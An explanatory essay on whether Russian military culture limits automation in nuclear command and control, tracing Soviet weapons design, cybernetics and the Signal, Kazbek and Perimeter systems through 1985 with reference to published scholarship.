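# Russian Military Culture and Automation in Nuclear Command and Control

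## What nuclear command does and where machines could enter it

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide whether to use its own weapons and send them the order. Russia inherited its system from the Soviet Union. The system covers land-based intercontinental missiles, which belong to a separate service called the Strategic Missile Forces, as well as missile-carrying submarines and long-range bombers. Computers have been part of it since the 1960s.

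How much further Russia will automate nuclear command is disputed. The Soviet Union automated the sending of launch orders and built Perimeter, a reserve system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. But Russia's armed forces have a reputation for distrusting complicated technology and preferring simple, proven equipment, which would make them slow to automate anything nuclear. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, the Russian armaments programme for 2027 to 2036, which the Kremlin finalised in December 2025, provides for the broad integration of AI into the strategic nuclear forces.

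### Five functions

"Automating nuclear command" can mean anything from scheduling repairs to firing missiles, so it helps to split the work into five functions and judge each separately.

Maintenance, training, logistics and site security are support tasks that keep the weapons and their crews ready. Shakirov's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) describes a Russian model for diagnosing faults in Strategic Missile Forces equipment, which calculates how much weight to give each sign of a fault. An error in the model's output would probably lead a technician to replace the wrong part.

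Early warning is the detection of incoming missiles by satellite and radar. Petr Topychkanov's chapter on Russia in Boulanin's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019) draws on an early 1970s description by General Ivan Anureev, a consultant to the Soviet General Staff. A radar's computers compared many successive observations of an object to remove random errors. They then used its angle and range to calculate its altitude, direction, speed and time to arrival. No human could have done this fast enough, so designers treated automation as a requirement from the start.

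Once there is a decision to make, software might advise decision-makers by merging reports from several sensors into one picture, or by comparing and ranking possible responses to a threat. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, finds that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Russia, seem to agree that AI has a place in this kind of decision support.

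A machine could in principle make the launch decision, the choice to use nuclear weapons, if someone connected sensors to a launch mechanism and set the launch conditions beforehand. Perimeter is the closest Russian example because, in some accounts, sensors and a timer help establish that an attack has occurred and that the leaders are no longer responding.

Transmission carries the order to the people or devices that fire. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, describes a generation of command equipment, due to be introduced from 2016, that can send combat orders directly to missile launchers. Orders sent this way presumably pass through fewer people.

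John Borrie, another contributor to Boulanin's volume, compares nuclear command to a dumb-bell. One weight is warning and the other is the response after a decision, and both already rely heavily on machines. The bar between them is assessment and decision, which people still handle themselves, as far as outsiders know. Borrie worries that better software will shorten the bar until the weights touch. A fault in the warning system could then reach the weapons with nobody in a position to stop it.

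### Automated, automatic, AI-assisted

Take three machines: a radar that computes a missile's track, a program that recommends a response, and a device that launches.

The radar is part of an *automated* system, in which machines do much of the work but a person must act before any of it affects the weapons. The launching device is *automatic* because, once somebody has switched it on, it completes its task without further human action. The recommending program is *AI-assisted* if its software has learned from data or imitates an expert's judgement, and if a person still decides. A program that only looked up the prescribed response in a table would be automated but not AI-assisted.

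These labels depend on where one draws the boundary of the task. The radar completes its calculation unaided, and Ryabikhin reports that the Soviet designers wanted warning messages to go out with as little operator involvement as possible. The warning message is therefore close to automatic, but the steps from that message to a missile launch are not. A box in Boulanin's volume defines the term differently, using "automatic" only for machines that follow a fixed procedure and cannot cope with variation in their surroundings. It also notes that experts disagree about where automation ends and autonomy begins. For nuclear command, it is more useful to distinguish systems by whether a human must act, because that act is the last point at which someone could refuse.

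However, having a person in the launch process does not always mean that the person makes a decision. Bruce Blair, a former US Air Force officer whom Borrie cites, argued that American missile crews who launch on preset instructions when set conditions are met are components of an automated system. The same can happen to people with full authority to decide. In 2003 the crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq had the final say over firing, and they shot down two friendly aircraft because they trusted their radar systems. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) uses the case to illustrate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. In the false alarm of 1983, by contrast, a Soviet duty officer doubted what his screen showed. An AI-assisted system still formally requires a person to act, but that person may exercise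 little judgment.

The kind of software matters too. Cold War nuclear systems followed handwritten rules that specified which step to take for a given reading. Such programs work well in situations their engineers foresaw but badly in others. Learning systems instead find patterns in data. Saltini lists their faults for nuclear use, mainly that they produce confident errors and that nobody can fully trace how they reached a result. They also have very little data to train on, because nuclear attacks and crises have been rare.

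Russian usage of the term "artificial intelligence" adds to the confusion. In an article reviewed by the NATO Defense College, Vasily Burenok, the president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences, complained that it is fashionable to call anything with a simple algorithm artificial intelligence. A Russian announcement of "AI" in a missile unit may therefore describe equipment of a kind that engineers already knew in the 1970s.

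### From the briefcase to the missile crew

Three people in Russia have a nuclear briefcase, the Cheget: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The briefcase is a portable terminal of Kazbek, the leadership's nuclear command network. It sends a code permitting the use of nuclear weapons to the command posts of the missile forces, and it contains no firing button.

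It is not certain how many of the three must take part. Ryabikhin, a Russian researcher who served in the Soviet air force, writes that permission takes effect when the code arrives from at least two terminals. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that most accounts give the same figure, while the Union of Concerned Scientists considers it unclear whether an order needs all three. All these sources agree that the arrangement prevents one person from launching alone. An American president can order a launch without anyone's consent, so the Russian procedure is more restrictive on this point.

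From there the order passes down through the Strategic Missile Forces, which direct their units from a bunker 30 metres underground at Vlasikha, near Moscow. Four identical shifts take turns on duty in the bunker, which has constant links to all the combat posts, where almost 6,000 officers are on duty. The order finally reaches the crews who carry out the launch. Submarines and bombers have their own command systems.

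Software could replace or advise a person at every link in this chain. The two-terminal rule shows that Moscow does not rely on any single official, including the president, but it offers little evidence of how Moscow views machines. A government so wary of individuals might welcome a device that cannot disobey, or it might control the device as tightly as it does its human subordinates.

### What the record ought to show

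Topychkanov writes in Boulanin's volume that Moscow has "been reluctant to provide a central role for autonomy" in its nuclear forces, although they have used it widely in command, missile defence and early warning. He expects its future role to depend on technical progress and on changes in Russia's nuclear posture and planning. One cultural explanation for the reluctance is that officers who distrust complex technology keep it away from their most dangerous weapons, but Topychkanov does not attribute it to culture.

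If culture were the main cause, machines should be scarce in all five functions. They should have arrived later than in the United States even where Soviet engineers could build them, and officers should have expressed distrust of them when writing for one another. Signs of caution alone would not show a specifically Russian influence, because caution about machines is common everywhere. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people still preferred human forecasters after seeing an algorithm outperform them, and a disputed survey in which American ground controllers preferred crewed aircraft to drones. In 2016 the American general in charge of the bomber force said of the new B-21 that he liked having a "man in the loop".

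The preference for simple, proven systems is a separate claim, although people often conflate the two. It allows for machines, provided they are simple. If the claim is right, we would expect Russia to keep rule-based equipment in service for decades and either exclude learning software or confine it to support tasks. Here too the comparison with America is awkward, because the US system for passing orders to strategic forces, which dates from 1963, was still running on floppy disks in 2016, according to Borrie. A preference for simplicity is also a weaker safeguard against automatic launch than it seems, because the simplest way to guarantee retaliation would be to wire a sensor to a transmitter. That arrangement has far fewer parts than a chain of officers and leaves nobody able to refuse.

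Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, makes a prediction that conflicts with both. It starts from the always/never dilemma. A nuclear force must always be able to fire when its leaders order it and must never fire when they have not, and no design fully satisfies both demands. Automation can help with "always", because machines are fast and can still act if the leaders are killed, but it makes "never" harder to guarantee, because machines fail in ways their owners did not foresee. A state that is sure it could retaliate after a first strike therefore gains little from automation, while one that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first hour may accept the risk of accident as the smaller danger.

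Horowitz and colleagues argue that such a state would use automation in early warning, to react faster; in unmanned vehicles that can carry nuclear weapons and stay out for long periods; in target selection; and in its launch posture. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) restates the argument for today's AI and keeps confidence in retaliation central. Russia fits the argument imperfectly. Its arsenal is large, and Horowitz thinks its interest in unmanned submarines and bombers comes from a sense of inferiority in conventional weapons, which makes it rely more on nuclear ones. He adds that autocrats want to keep control themselves, which is a reason not to delegate to software, but they also distrust their soldiers, who could mutiny when software would not.

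The 2026 article acknowledges that evidence on AI in nuclear forces barely exists yet, and there are reasons to doubt that fear leads so directly to automation. Horowitz thinks that even a military afraid of decapitation, a strike that kills the leadership, would probably stop short of fully automating its warning system, since it wants control of its weapons and knows that algorithms fail. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that a threatened state can instead make its missiles more mobile or prepare to launch them before the enemy's warheads land. Automation also appeals to people in secure countries. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes two American writers, Lowther and McGiffin, who proposed in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, although Horowitz treats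 the United States as the model of a confident nuclear power.

Still, his argument makes predictions that can be checked against the historical record. Automation should have advanced when Moscow most feared a disarming first strike and become less urgent when that fear eased. It should also have been concentrated in the functions that such a strike threatens, above all warning and transmission. The evidence of fear has to come from doctrine or from what commanders said at the time, because using the automation itself as evidence would make the test circular.

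Nuclear-armed states publish little about their command systems, and Saltini thinks outsiders can reach only an approximate understanding of them. Even the history is unsettled. Borrie and Topychkanov, writing in the same book, disagree about whether Perimeter and the "Dead Hand" of Western accounts are one system or two. We can't infer from this secrecy what Moscow built, but it probably means the evidence will include fuller testimony from retired officers about old systems and very little about the ones now in service.

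Public statements do not fully fill the gap either, because a government can benefit from being believed even when what it says is false. A paper that Defense One (2021) reported on suggests that Russia may try to put AI into nuclear command partly to convince Washington that killing the Russian leadership would not prevent retaliation. Announcing such a system serves much of that purpose whether or not the software works. A pledge to keep humans in control is just as hard to verify from outside.

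## The 1950s to the 1970s: simple weapons and computerised command

The best evidence that Moscow prefers simple equipment comes from Soviet tanks, aircraft and engines that Western analysts examined during the Cold War. Arthur Alexander of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, collected much of it. In *Design to Price*, Alexander (1973) described designers who improved proven models piece by piece and standardised their parts. In *The Process of Soviet Weapons Design*, Alexander (1978) found the same habits in ships, armour, missiles and aircraft. The equipment was simple, different weapons shared components, designs changed gradually, and designers accepted limited performance.

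Over the same decades, the Soviet Union spent enormous sums on systems that used computers to track missiles. Some of its officers also wrote enthusiastically about using mathematics to command troops.

### Weapons for a conscript army

American analysts compared a Soviet jet engine with an American one of about the same age and performance. The Soviet engine had roughly a tenth as many parts, cost about a third as much to build and needed one-twelfth of the maintenance hours per flight hour. The American specification required a fixed idling speed, so the American engine had sensors and servomechanisms to maintain it. The Soviet designers fitted a stop on the throttle and let the idling speed vary with the weather. According to Alexander, the analysts could find no good reason for the American requirement. He concedes that this was an unusually good Soviet engine, but he saw the same approach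 in others.

He could test his theory on new evidence after a Soviet pilot landed a MiG-25 interceptor in Japan in September 1976. Its designers had built it only to catch fast targets at high altitude, and economised on nearly everything else. They made the airframe mainly from steel and aluminium instead of titanium, left most rivets unground and used vacuum tubes for most of the electronics. The cockpit had about half as many instruments as an American F-4 from the same period. The radar was out of date by American standards, but it was one of the most powerful that any aircraft had carried and therefore hard to jam. These choices reduced the MiG-25's range and payload, and it performed much worse away from its intended height and speed.

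The aircraft could also be simple because controllers on the ground directed much of the interception, so the pilot needed less equipment on board. This moved part of the complexity into the command network. Counting the parts in a Soviet weapon can therefore understate how complicated the whole system was, and a preference for simple weapons may even increase the need for elaborate central control.

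The T-62 tank shows that Soviet designers would risk new technology in one component when it let them simplify others. The tank had a manual gearbox, lever steering, a 40-year-old engine design and no rangefinder, and it cost perhaps a third to a half less than the American M60A1. Alexander traces its design, subsystem by subsystem, to a 1930 tank by the American engineer J. Walter Christie, whose tanks the US Army's ordnance department had rejected. But the T-62's smooth-bore gun was new, and Alexander puts it at least 20 years ahead of any other country's. Its shells travelled so fast that the fire-control system could be much simpler.

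Alexander attributes the pattern mainly to military doctrine and the planned economy. Russian planners had long expected to fight with mass armies, which needed weapons that conscripts could learn quickly, that rarely broke down and that factories could make cheaply. Shared parts and few moving pieces also made the weapons easier to maintain. American aerospace analysts called the MiG-25 "unsurpassed in the ease of maintenance and servicing".

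The economy also pushed designers toward simple weapons. Planners allocated materials far in advance, shortages were common, and a design bureau that asked for a new component might not get it. Reusing an old one was safer, especially since failure brought penalties. Alexander (1982) adds in *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* that each ministry guarded its independence. Russians used to say that dealings between ministries were harder than negotiations between hostile countries. Proposing a complicated weapon that needed parts from several ministries was therefore risky.

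Soviet leaders could override these incentives. Stalin did so for the atomic bomb and then for long-range missiles. In both cases, scientists saw the military potential, the leadership forced scattered organisations to cooperate, and a permanent ministry later took over the work. Nuclear command also had the leadership's attention, so the habits of tank designers are a poor guide to it.

Alexander's evidence is limited even for ordinary weapons, since the Soviet hardware he could study closely reflected the technology of the mid-1960s at the latest. He presents simplicity as a tendency, with considerable overlap between Soviet and American weapons, and by 1982 he was reporting that Soviet weapons had become more complex. Two Russian military writers, Vorobyov and Kiselyov, described the period rather differently in 2013. McDermott (2021), in *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character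 of War*, quotes their claim that three to five generations of conventional weapons replaced one another in about 40 years, with the greatest emphasis on the latest science. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because small changes add up. Alexander notes that a series of modest steps led from the German V2 rocket to the first Soviet intercontinental missile.

### Where the computers went

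In the early 1950s the main users of Soviet computers were rocket engineers and scientists on the atomic project. Barskiy and Revich write in *Вычислительная техника и программирование в ЦНИИ 45 Министерства обороны (1960-1990)*, a history of computing at a defence ministry research institute, that from the second half of the decade the main customers for fast machines were the builders of missile defences, missile-warning systems and networks for tracking objects in space.

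Petr Topychkanov, in Boulanin's volume, also cites Yuri Revich's estimate that Soviet research and development on missile defence and early warning cost more from the 1950s to the early 1970s than the country's missile and space programmes combined. The total includes much besides computers, and Topychkanov says only that computer development was a significant part of it. Even if the estimate is well off, a leadership generally averse to complex machinery is unlikely to have spent on this scale.

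Missile defence left little choice but to automate. According to a Soviet military article translated by the CIA (1978), its radars had to alert command posts to a launch and work out where the missiles had come from, so that Soviet forces could attack the launch sites. They also had to send trajectories to the interceptor batteries while the missiles were still in flight, and keep tables of the paths of all satellites.

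General Ivan Anureev, a General Staff consultant, described how radar computers calculate a missile's track and divided their processing into three levels. At the sensor level, the aim was to get data from the radar faster by improving how it scanned the sky, detected objects and followed them. A radar that spends equal time on every patch of sky wastes most of that time, so it helps to have a computer choose where to point the beam next.

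The data-processing system turned the sensor's noisy echoes into tracks. Anureev wanted to shorten this step because it reduced the time left for interception.

Anureev called the last level decision-making. When several objects arrived together, the computer could choose in microseconds the order in which to hit them. This was a choice about the use of weapons, and some Soviet interceptors carried nuclear warheads. He evidently thought it a proper job for a machine. But the computer was only ordering targets in a defence that people had already decided to mount, which is different from choosing to start a nuclear attack.

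Soviet researchers were also interested in machines that did more than follow fixed rules. *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* traces work on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on connected nerve cells, to an institute founded in 1962 at Zelenograd, near Moscow. The physicist Vitaly Stafeyev ran the institute, and the work was intended for missile defence.

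However, Soviet spending on a system does not prove that the military trusted it. In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet missiles could hit a fly in outer space, but according to Alexander none of the three systems the air defence forces tried in the 1960s was fully effective against missiles. By 1967 one of their own generals was saying that it was too early to continue deployment and that much more research and experimentation was needed. He doubted a complex system because it did not work well enough.

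The pattern of spending also fits Horowitz's argument that fear of a first strike drives automation, but the support is weak because intercepting a missile requires a computer whether or not a country fears a first strike. The United States also built a computerised air defence network, SAGE, in the 1950s.

### Cybernetics and the control of troops

Soviet ideologists were at first hostile to the idea of thinking machines. In May 1950 Boris Agapov, science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, mocked the American enthusiasm for them. Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* recounts his claim that capitalists dreamed of replacing workers and soldiers with obedient robots, because human soldiers could refuse to fight for them. The Soviet armed forces still needed computers. Gerovitch, a historian of Soviet science, places early computing somewhere between physics, which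 the leadership largely protected because of the bomb, and biology, where ideology did great damage.

Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer who headed the defence ministry's first computer centre, helped to end the hostility to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. In 1955 he co-wrote one of the first Soviet articles to defend it. He also worked on the M-100, a fast computer for processing radar data. In 1959 he sent the leadership a plan for a national network of military computer centres that would also help to run the civilian economy. The ministry rejected it, and Kitov lost his post and his party membership. He had criticised the ministry's use of computers in the plan, which would also have obliged it to share them with civilians, so its reaction reflected jealousy of its territory more than any dislike of machines.

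The Russian Virtual Computer Museum dates the ministry's interest in using computers for data processing and control, as well as scientific calculation, to the late 1950s. Soviet officers called the general aim the automation of troop control, which meant using machines to collect reports, make calculations, prepare plans and pass on orders. In 1962 a Colonel N. Zubkov contributed to an article titled "Automation of Troop Control Processes Must be Comprehensive" in the secret edition of the journal *Military Thought*.

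Zubkov returned to the subject five years later. In *The Use of Mathematical Network Planning Methods in Military Affairs*, Pospelov, Zubkov and Barishpolets (1967) proposed treating a military operation as a network of tasks, some of which cannot begin until others have finished. The longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, sets the minimum time for the operation, so speeding up a task outside that chain saves no time. Officers at the Military Artillery Academy had applied the method to preparing a missile system for launch and found that 21 men could do the work of 29. Trials with troops confirmed the figure, and the smaller crew did not have to work harder.

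Battle is less predictable than a maintenance drill, so the three officers modelled it differently. They followed the work of each headquarters from the detection of an enemy nuclear weapon to its destruction by the missiles of a front, the Soviet term for a group of armies. These were not intercontinental missiles. Each task had a range of possible durations, and its outcome could determine which task came next. The officers ran the model repeatedly with random values to produce a spread of total times. They also gave each task a "coefficient of criticality", the probability that it would lie on the critical path in any one run. A task with a coefficient of 0.8, for example, would hold up the whole operation in four runs out of five, making it an obvious place to try to save time.

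The officers could then work out the probability of striking first by comparing their own times with the time the enemy needed to fire or move the launcher away. If the probability was too low, they wrote, command had to be radically reorganised.

Writing in a secret journal for fellow officers, Pospelov and colleagues complained that too many recommendations about command still rested on reasoning and field exercises alone. They thought no exercise could reproduce a nuclear war. Any distrust of machines and formal methods should have surfaced in such a journal, but they wanted formal methods used more. They were specialists promoting their own method, so ordinary commanders may not have agreed. They also did not propose that a computer should command anything. Their models described the work of human staffs, and they used the mathematics to find delays.

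The article also contains some evidence of fear that does not depend on the automation itself. It describes plans in case of a surprise attack at the very start of a war as especially important. It also calls for diagrams prepared in advance, so that replacements could take over quickly if commanders and control posts were lost. The Soviet leadership later faced the same problem at the top of the nuclear chain of command.

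Viktor Bokarev, a colonel-engineer, made the most ambitious claims in *Cybernetics and Warfare*, which the defence ministry published in 1969. He examined ways to model the human mind and concluded that artificial reasoning would be feasible in the future. The book's publication shows that a serving officer could discuss thinking machines openly less than 20 years after Agapov had ridiculed them, although the ministry's imprint does not make Bokarev's views official policy.

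Equipment lagged well behind the theory. Riddle's *Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Army* dates the first automated command systems to the 1950s, alongside the missile programme, and their spread to aviation, the navy and the ground forces to the 1960s through the 1980s. There were never enough of them, and the forces also lacked the communications, reconnaissance and navigation equipment to make them useful. Separate branches of the defence industry had developed military computers for separate customers, which probably made these problems worse. As a result of the shortages, the army did not rely on such systems in its campaigns for two decades after the Soviet collapse. Russian officers in the field made little use of computers in those years mainly because they did not have them, rather than because they disliked them.

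### Does culture explain anything more?

Dima Adamsky, an Israeli scholar of strategy, made the best-known cultural argument in *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010). Soviet theorists worked out how computers and precision weapons would change war before their own forces had much of the hardware, while the Americans built the hardware first and developed the theory later. Adamsky attributes the difference partly to styles of thought, arguing that Soviet officers tended to consider war as a whole system and Americans tended to solve one problem at a time. According to McDermott, Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's internal think tank, circulated ideas taken directly from Soviet military journals.

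Cost and industrial weakness explain why the Soviet Union lacked the weapons, but not why its officers developed the theory early. Being unable to afford the technology may have given them more reason to study an opponent who could, and McDermott does say that the Soviet debate drew on assessments of Western computers and weapons. Even if Adamsky is right, the culture he describes is keenly interested in technology and gives no reason to expect officers to resist automation.

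In 2021 Chatham House, a London research institute, drew a contrast closer to the popular image. It described an American culture of innovation that is optimistic about technology and expects new inventions to solve military problems. It saw the Russian approach to military AI as more pragmatic, using the technology to strengthen established methods of fighting. Russian developers tend to add robotic functions to existing vehicles instead of designing new ones, much as the designers Alexander described put new guns on old tanks.

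This is probably the best evidence for a lasting cultural trait, because the planned economy that Alexander blamed no longer exists. Alexander (1990) argued in *Perestroika and Change in Soviet Weapons Acquisition* that the Soviet way of acquiring weapons had suited the country's doctrine and economic base from the 1930s to the 1980s, and that both were then changing. If the habit outlasted them, it may have deeper roots. But the material reasons for it remain. Chatham House also reports that Russia spends far less on research than the United States or China and depends on foreign equipment to make its electronics. A military with little money and many old vehicles will modify them whatever its culture. The Chatham House paper also finds the Russian defence establishment enthusiastic about AI and more willing than the American military to try unfinished systems in combat. That willingness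 matters for battlefield software, and it is hard to reconcile with a culture that trusts only proven equipment.

Distinguishing the influence of culture from that of cost, industry and training would require a machine that Moscow could afford, Soviet industry could build and trained crews could operate, but that officers rejected anyway. Tanks and fighters are not such a case, because cost, industry and training all favoured simple designs. Missile defence is closer to the opposite, since Moscow pursued it for years even though it was expensive and very hard to build. The doctrine of mass armies is older than the Soviet state and can fairly be considered part of Russian culture. But it concerns equipment for millions of conscripts, while a nuclear command post needs only a few machines, which specialists can run.

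### Distrust of people

According to Horowitz, autocrats fear that their soldiers may disobey. That fear can outweigh a distrust of complicated equipment. Agapov had accused the capitalists of wanting soldiers who could not refuse orders, but a Soviet leader had much the same reason to want them.

Several details from these decades are compatible with this. Ground controllers directed the MiG-25, which left its pilot less to decide. Pospelov and colleagues listed both accidents and human participation among the things that make a military system unpredictable. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the false alarm of 1983, later said that his warning system's main computer was "specially constructed in such a way that no one could affect" its operation.

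None of this proves a political motive. Ground control reduced the equipment an aircraft had to carry. The three officers were discussing variation in how long people take to do their work, and they wanted better methods to save time. Any state would also want to stop a lone operator from tampering with its missile warnings. The need for speed is enough to explain the computers in radar stations. So distrust is a useful explanation only where a machine removes someone's chance to refuse an order, or to act without one, and saves little time.

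Nor does distrust favour every kind of automation. A leader who replaces officers with software still depends on the engineers who write it and the technicians who maintain it, who may be harder to supervise than the officers were. A machine that launches by itself also takes the decision away from the leader. A suspicious leadership would therefore have good reason to automate the transmission of its orders, so that they passed through few hands, but much less reason to let a machine decide when to give them.

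## 1967 to 1985: automated launch orders and the refusal of a fully automatic launch

Through most of the 1960s, a Soviet nuclear order travelled over the same cables and radio links as any other military order. The receiving unit checked the code in the order against one that the General Staff had distributed beforehand, but nothing inside the missile stopped a crew from firing without the code. As a cruder safeguard, the earliest missiles stood on duty without warheads, which a separate part of the defence ministry kept in storage (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*).

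In the second half of the 1960s, the Soviet Union deployed silo-based missiles that could stay ready to launch, and their crews took custody of them with the warheads already fitted. Moscow now had to be able to send orders to those crews within minutes and prevent them from launching on their own. Over the next twenty years, Soviet engineers automated most of the process of sending a launch order from the General Staff to the missiles. They also designed a device that would have started a launch without any human decision, but senior officers appear to have rejected it.

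### Signal and the 13-second order

The American journalist David Hoffman describes the early steps toward automation in *The Dead Hand*, relying heavily on Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on communications for the missile forces. Under the older procedure, officers kept sealed packets in a safe and opened them when the order came. This was slow, and headquarters had no dependable way to call the order back. In 1967 the missile forces introduced Signal, which sent a small set of fixed commands by machine, including one to cancel. Signal automated the sending of orders, but a launch command had no effect until a crew acted on it. In the mid-1970s its successor, Signal-M, extended the link from the top of the chain of command to the lowest level in the field.

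As the Cold War ended, Andrew Marshall's Pentagon office paid the contractor BDM to interview Soviet officers and weapons officials. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) collected the results in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. One interviewee was Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired colonel-general who had been responsible for the Strategic Missile Forces' control systems. In *Document 27 Interview with Colonel General* (1992), he said that a decision took 13 seconds to get from Moscow to every launch site in the Soviet Union. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first warheads landed, so the leaders could take more than ten minutes to decide and still launch in time.

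If Korobushin's figures are right, automating the transmission of orders gave people longer to think. But he was describing a plan to launch before the enemy's warheads arrived, and Podvig believes that Soviet planners mainly expected to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory. If Podvig is right, speed mattered less than whether any link for sending orders would survive.

### Kazbek, Cheget and the codes

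A fast link also delivers a mistaken or unauthorised order quickly. Podvig reports that the designers studied how many people should take part in a launch decision and aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. His source, a 2002 interview given more than 30 years after the work began, is evidence of what the designers aimed for but not of what they achieved.

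Their main protection was to separate permission from the launch order. In peacetime the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order. The leadership must first send what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which opens the channels that a launch order would use. Sending it is the main job of the Cheget briefcases. In a suspected attack, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. The early-warning system sends an alarm to the General Staff's command centre. Terminals called Krokus show senior officers the estimated scale of the attack and where the warheads may land.
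2. After checking the alarm, the duty officer sets up a conference call over a secure network called Kavkaz. It probably has to include all three holders of the Cheget briefcases.
3. If they agree, they send the preliminary command from their Cheget terminals. No missile launches at this point, so they can afford to send it on incomplete evidence.
4. Once they have confirmation of the attack, they may issue the launch order. The General Staff sends it on with a code that proves it is genuine, a code for the chosen type of strike and the codes that unlock the weapons.

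The leaders could still decide not to respond. Podvig was told that they might have treated a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, as an accident.

Another lock, which served the same purpose as the two-terminal rule, restricted the leaders themselves. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, the system would not accept a launch order until the early-warning network had produced a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, the leader and the defence minister would have had to order staff at the central command post to generate that signal by hand.

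These later accounts are less independent than they look. The 2001 chapter states that almost no information exists about the command system and that it relies on a few open publications, chiefly by Bruce Blair and Yarynich. Podvig's 2025 paper cites Yarynich for many of the same points, so where the two accounts agree, both may be repeating Yarynich, a well-informed colonel.

In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) warns against reading too much into the briefcases. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details for him. He reports that the military in both the United States and the Soviet Union held all the codes needed for an all-out attack, so the president's part was not physically necessary. The Soviet General Staff kept the unlocking codes to stop lower levels from launching without authority. The locks physically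 restrained the missile crews, but the General Staff itself was under much weaker restraint.

Unlocking codes did not speed up a launch, so they suggest that Soviet leaders distrusted their own personnel. But the United States fitted similar locks to many of its weapons, so this distrust was not unique to the Soviet Union.

### Launching past the crew

The missile crew was the last group of people who could refuse a launch order. Blair reported that Moscow could fire its modern land-based missiles, including those carried on trucks, by radio without their crews, and that "weapons commanders in the field may be completely bypassed." *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* makes this claim only for missiles in silos.

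Bypassing a crew saves little time, so the motive could have been fear that officers would refuse to launch. Ryabikhin says instead that the system had to work even if the personnel at the missile units were dead. The same equipment serves both purposes, but the open accounts give some support to Ryabikhin's explanation, because they describe bypassing the crews as part of a reserve channel for use after the ordinary links have failed. A government worried mainly about disobedience would have wanted to bypass its crews in every launch.

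### Perimeter and its command rockets

That reserve channel was Perimeter. Topychkanov, in Boulanin's volume, writes that the government decided to develop it in 1974, two years after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty let each superpower defend only one region against missiles. Since neither could block an attack, each had to deter one by ensuring it could retaliate, which required missiles and command links that would survive the attack. Topychkanov adds that the limit on missile defence allowed Moscow to spend more on command systems.

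Podvig traces the reasoning to the late 1960s, when rival design bureaus were arguing over which missiles to build and how to use them. A government commission considered launch on warning, or launching after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. It recommended that Soviet forces absorb the attack and then retaliate. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so Moscow could expect many of its own missiles to survive, but it could use them only if a launch order reached them.

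This fits Horowitz's prediction that a state will automate the functions that a first strike threatens. The timing fits less well, because in 1974 relations with Washington were fairly relaxed and, according to Podvig, the Soviet military was confident that its missiles would survive. Korobushin, however, said he had firmly believed from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s that the United States was willing and able to strike first. Nearly all the Soviet interviewees in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) recalled that fear. Memories collected after the Cold War are weaker evidence than statements from the time, but Moscow may well have been both confident about its missiles and anxious about its command posts.

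John Borrie, in the same volume as Topychkanov, places the origin of the Dead Hand in the early 1980s, when Ronald Reagan was building up American forces and proposing a missile defence. Reagan's policies cannot explain the rockets, because Military Review's *System "Perimeter"* dates the completion of work on them to March 1982, a year before he announced the missile defence plan. They could help explain why some people then wanted to give the rockets an automatic trigger, and Borrie does treat the Dead Hand as separate from Perimeter.

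The rockets were missiles with a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. Blair describes how they would have worked:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a message to a special radio station. The message contains part of the unlocking codes and prepares the station to act on its own.
2. Equipment at the station monitors its contact with the General Staff and watches for nuclear explosions nearby.
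3. If it loses contact and detects explosions, the apparatus assembles a launch order, complete with codes. It sends the order through a buried low-frequency antenna to command rockets up to 600 miles away.
4. The rockets record the order, launch themselves and fly over the missile fields, broadcasting it for about half an hour.
5. Receivers at the surviving missiles pick up the order, and the missiles launch.

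Blair says a small team had to be at the station to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and that everything else was automated.

On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart and saw nothing unusual about them. Blair later learned that the launches were a trial of the whole chain. The General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket flew within radio range of missile fields in Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile, which flew from its silo to a test area in Kamchatka. The trial is good evidence that the rockets worked but provides little evidence about the sensors, since there were no nuclear explosions for them to detect.

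The equipment had to survive the attack it was meant to respond to. Korobushin said that the command rockets' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with just over 100 for ordinary missile silos. Military Review describes tests in which the hardware kept working under nuclear effects stronger than the specification required. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes Perimeter as a "troubled system, partially automatic" that Yarynich was ordered to perfect. According to Military Review, it went on combat duty in January 1985, but Ryabikhin says it was introduced in 1986.

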